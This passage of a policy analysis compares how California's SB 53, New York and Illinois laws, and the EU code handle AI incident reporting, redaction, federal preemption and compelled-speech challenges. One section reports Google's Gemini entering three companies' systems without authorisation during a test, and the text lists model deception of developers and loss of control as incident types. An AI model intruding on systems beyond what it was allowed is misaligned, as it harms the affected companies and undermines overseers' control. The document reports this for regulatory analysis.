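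The incident rules in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice cover much less severe harm than California's. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a single death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Most of this information goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The code covers more kinds of harm than the state laws but gives the public less information.

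| | Deadline for reporting an incident | What the public sees | What only the authorities see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments at each release | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk |
| New York | 72 hours | The same | The same |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries, where necessary | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |

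The AI Act has larger penalties than the state laws. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

### Why the worst news may stay confidential

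Under the state laws, the public learns more about released models than about incidents or unreleased models. California and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests. Developers may also redact the documents they publish as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Unlike a company that relies on the EU's trade-secret exemption, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

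Developers will describe weaknesses more frankly if their reports are confidential, and a public account of how a model got out might help someone else release one. But the public can't press a regulator to act on a report it hasn't seen, and companies with the same weakness may not learn of it unless the office warns them.

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and critical safety incidents should be very rare. If the office received two reports in a year, it might struggle to publish anything useful about them without revealing which developers were involved.

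Confidential reports can still reach investors. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) gives the example of Cruise, whose self-driving car hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. State and federal rules required the company to give regulators the full account, which came out after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a judge let key claims proceed after comparing the regulatory record with the company's public statements.

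The same could happen to an AI developer that reported a loss of control to New York but told shareholders that its safeguards were reliable. Pao and colleagues see a similar danger in a new Connecticut law, which requires large developers to give their directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymised reports of catastrophic risk. After a disaster, shareholders could use the summaries to argue that the directors knew of the risk. State safety laws can thus strengthen the investor system, because they produce records that would contradict a half-truth. They may also encourage lawyers to make public statements vaguer. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend plain, non-technical language because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal definition.

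### The weapons trial under SB 53

In the invented weapons trial, volunteers with basic training planned a mass-casualty weapon better with a model than with a search engine. SB 53 would require the developer to publish a summary of the assessment and its result when it released the model, regardless of whether the result mattered to investors or how likely an attack was. Jonas thought a 1 in 5,000 chance too remote to report and Marta disagreed, but their disagreement would not affect this requirement.

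Developers would also have to disclose reassuring results, so readers could tell a developer that found nothing from one that never looked. But each developer still writes the framework that determines which tests it runs and what counts as a worrying score, so it could choose a test that is too easy to pass.

Whether the finding amounts to a catastrophic risk is harder to decide. Ten thousand deaths are far above the threshold, but the volunteers may not have received "expert-level" help. The developer could also argue that the model only assembled facts that anyone could find. The comparison with a search engine weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because some people are bad at searching. These questions matter much less to the duty to publish than they would if the attorney general accused the developer of misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

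The timing of disclosure is less satisfactory. If the developer delayed the release by two months, the public would usually learn the result two months later. If it never released the model, the Office of Emergency Services would receive a summary of the result, but the public might never hear of it. The trial does not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.

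### Gemini's three intrusions under SB 53

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May 2026 and, by Google's account, did no damage. The conduct resembles an item on SB 53's list, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But SB 53 requires an incident report only when one of four kinds of critical safety incident has occurred. Nobody stole the model's weights, nobody was injured, and the harm was far below the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. There is also no sign that Gemini deceived Google, so Google would have nothing to report within 15 days. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would make no difference, because those states use the same kinds of incident.

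The intrusions are still evidence about what Gemini might do in a more serious case, so Google might have to consider them in its risk assessments. SB 53 does not count giving a model to an outside evaluator as a release, so Irregular's testing looks more like internal use, and any assessment of it would go to the state confidentially.

Most of the other intrusions that summer would probably have fallen outside the definition too. That makes it less likely that a regulator could spot patterns across developers, because it can combine only the incidents it learns about.

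The EU code, by contrast, might have required Google to report the three unauthorised entries. If they amount to a serious cybersecurity breach, Google had five days from learning of them to tell the AI Office. Google could argue that a harmless breach is not serious. Even if it lost that argument, its report to the AI Office would not have informed the public, who would still have learned of the entries from the Wall Street Journal.

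The FRONTIER Act would cover more incidents by counting any loss of control, and any unauthorised access to a model's weights, without requiring an injury. It would cover Gemini's intrusions only if a model that attacks the wrong target and then stops counts as out of control. A definition that broad would probably also include trivial incidents, but a regulator can sort a few hundred reports more easily than the public can guess at incidents that go unreported.

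### What a fixed line misses

Impact materiality lets each company set its own threshold, but SB 53 fixes one in law, so a developer can't raise it after seeing a bad result. The SB 53 threshold is also the same for companies of any size, unlike the threshold for financial materiality.

The threshold excludes serious harms just below it. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one that kills 60. The first would kill four people a year on average and the second 0.006, but only the second can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A company assessing its impacts under the EU standards would readily report the first model's danger.

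The single-incident requirement matters as much as the threshold of 50. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people over a year in 200 separate conversations, none of the deaths would count towards the threshold. The harm to teenagers that led to Meta's settlement was similarly spread across many separate cases.

California's list may not cover a cyberattack on a hospital in which a criminal directs a model through every step, because a human is supervising the model and the weapons item doesn't include cyber weapons, which the FRONTIER Act adds. The list also omits voter manipulation, which the EU code covers, and discrimination. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a tool for finding patients at high risk of poor health. The tool gave Black patients lower risk scores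 than White patients who were equally at risk. Such systems are usually much smaller than frontier models, so SB 53 would not apply to them even if its list included discrimination.

The committee called the risks from frontier models "speculative and remote" but potentially catastrophic, and contrasted them with the common, concrete harms of automated decisions. Lawmakers can reasonably address the two in separate laws. A narrow statute is easier to comply with and enforce, and a developer that had to report every kind of social harm might produce something like a 114-page sustainability report. But a fixed list of harms reflects its drafters' concerns at the time, while an open-ended test can cover new harms without an amendment. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring a state agency to recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but that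 review does not include the list of harms.

### Attempts to override the state laws

No federal statute had overridden the state laws by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency can override state AI laws.

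Congress has the power to override state AI laws. A Senate draft reported in September would have done so, while also imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Such obligations make up most of SB 53 and its successors.

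The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed that it override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so her version has better prospects than the original, though it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

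Industry argues that without a single rule, developers face conflicting state requirements. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The complaint about conflicting requirements is weaker than usual for the three frontier laws, because their definitions nearly match and a developer could meet the shortest deadline everywhere. California also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, if the state has approved one.

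### Compelled speech and the conflict minerals case

A disclosure law forces a company to speak, and the First Amendment protects companies from some forced speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. The government usually has to meet a much stricter standard for other forced speech. Disputes therefore tend to be about whether the information is purely factual and whether the setting is commercial.

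The conflict minerals rule is the best-known example of a disclosure requirement that served the public more than investors. Congress ordered the rule in 2010 to reduce the money that armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo earned from mining. It required companies, among other things, to state in their SEC reports and on their websites when their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 and again in 2015 that forcing companies to make this statement violated the First Amendment.

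Judge Raymond Randolph thought the phrase conveyed moral responsibility for the war, so a company could reasonably object to applying it to itself. The SEC had argued for more lenient review because this was securities regulation. Randolph answered that, by that reasoning, Congress could make companies report the working conditions in their foreign factories or their directors' political beliefs. Supporters of double materiality might welcome a requirement to report working conditions. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented because he considered the phrase a factual description that the rule defined and companies were free to explain. The rest of the rule survived, so companies still have to investigate their minerals and file reports, but they don't have to use the phrase.

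A law that required developers to call their models a danger to humanity would face much the same problem. SB 53 is more carefully drafted, because it prescribes no label and lets developers summarise their results in their own words. Rules that help customers choose a product are also easier to defend under *Zauderer*. Pao and colleagues report that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block another California law, on AI training data, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. xAI, which brought the case, is appealing the refusal, and the judge has not yet decided all of it.

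Developers have stronger precedents in the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind California's federal courts. In 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make online companies write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. Those reports were for the state and not for publication, so SB 53's quarterly summaries might be open to the same challenge even though they are confidential. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation.

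The state could reply that both laws drew companies into controversies over lawful speech, whereas helping to make nerve gas is illegal and not a matter of opinion. That seems a good answer for test results, such as how many volunteers produced a workable plan. It is weaker for a developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because experts disagree widely and any estimate is partly opinion.

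### The climate cases

The lawsuit over California's climate laws involves similar arguments. SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions, including those of their suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that the state was forcing companies to speak on a contested political subject. California replied that the reports contain commercial facts, and that investors and customers need reliable figures to judge companies' claims about the climate.

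A district judge refused to suspend SB 253 or SB 261 in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal, but not SB 253, and it heard arguments in January 2026. California's regulator set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline for emissions reports under SB 253. SB 261 concerns financial risk and SB 253 concerns a company's effect on the world, so the different treatment counts slightly against the view that investor-style disclosure is legally safer. Little can be inferred from it, however, because the court gave no reasons.

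### How far the SEC could go

The SEC is also limited to requiring what Congress has authorised. Securities law lets it demand information in the public interest or to protect investors. However, in a 1976 case about a different agency, the Supreme Court held that a reference to the public interest in a regulatory law takes its meaning from the law's purposes. For the SEC, those purposes mainly concern investors and fair markets, so its authority may not cover AI dangers that affect only the wider public.

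In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report material climate risks, and larger ones to report their own emissions if these were material. It defended the rule solely as serving investors, many of whom had asked for the information. Opponents argued that the SEC was making environmental policy in disguise, and that a rule so significant needed explicit authorisation from Congress. They cited *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court had used the second argument to reject a climate regulation.

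No court has decided who was right. The SEC suspended the rule within a month, pending the outcome of the case, and under new leadership it stopped defending the rule in March 2025. That September the appeals court put the case on hold until the agency either reconsidered the rule or defended it again. No company has ever had to comply with the rule, and the SEC is unlikely to revive it under Atkins.

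An SEC rule requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities to protect the public would be harder to defend than the SEC's climate rule, which at least defined materiality by what matters to investors. Congress could remove the objection that the SEC lacks authority by ordering the disclosure by statute, as it did for conflict minerals, though the First Amendment would still apply. States don't need the SEC's statutory authority, since protecting public safety is one of their ordinary powers. This is probably part of why a state legislature, and not the SEC, created the first general duties in the US to publish catastrophic-risk assessments.
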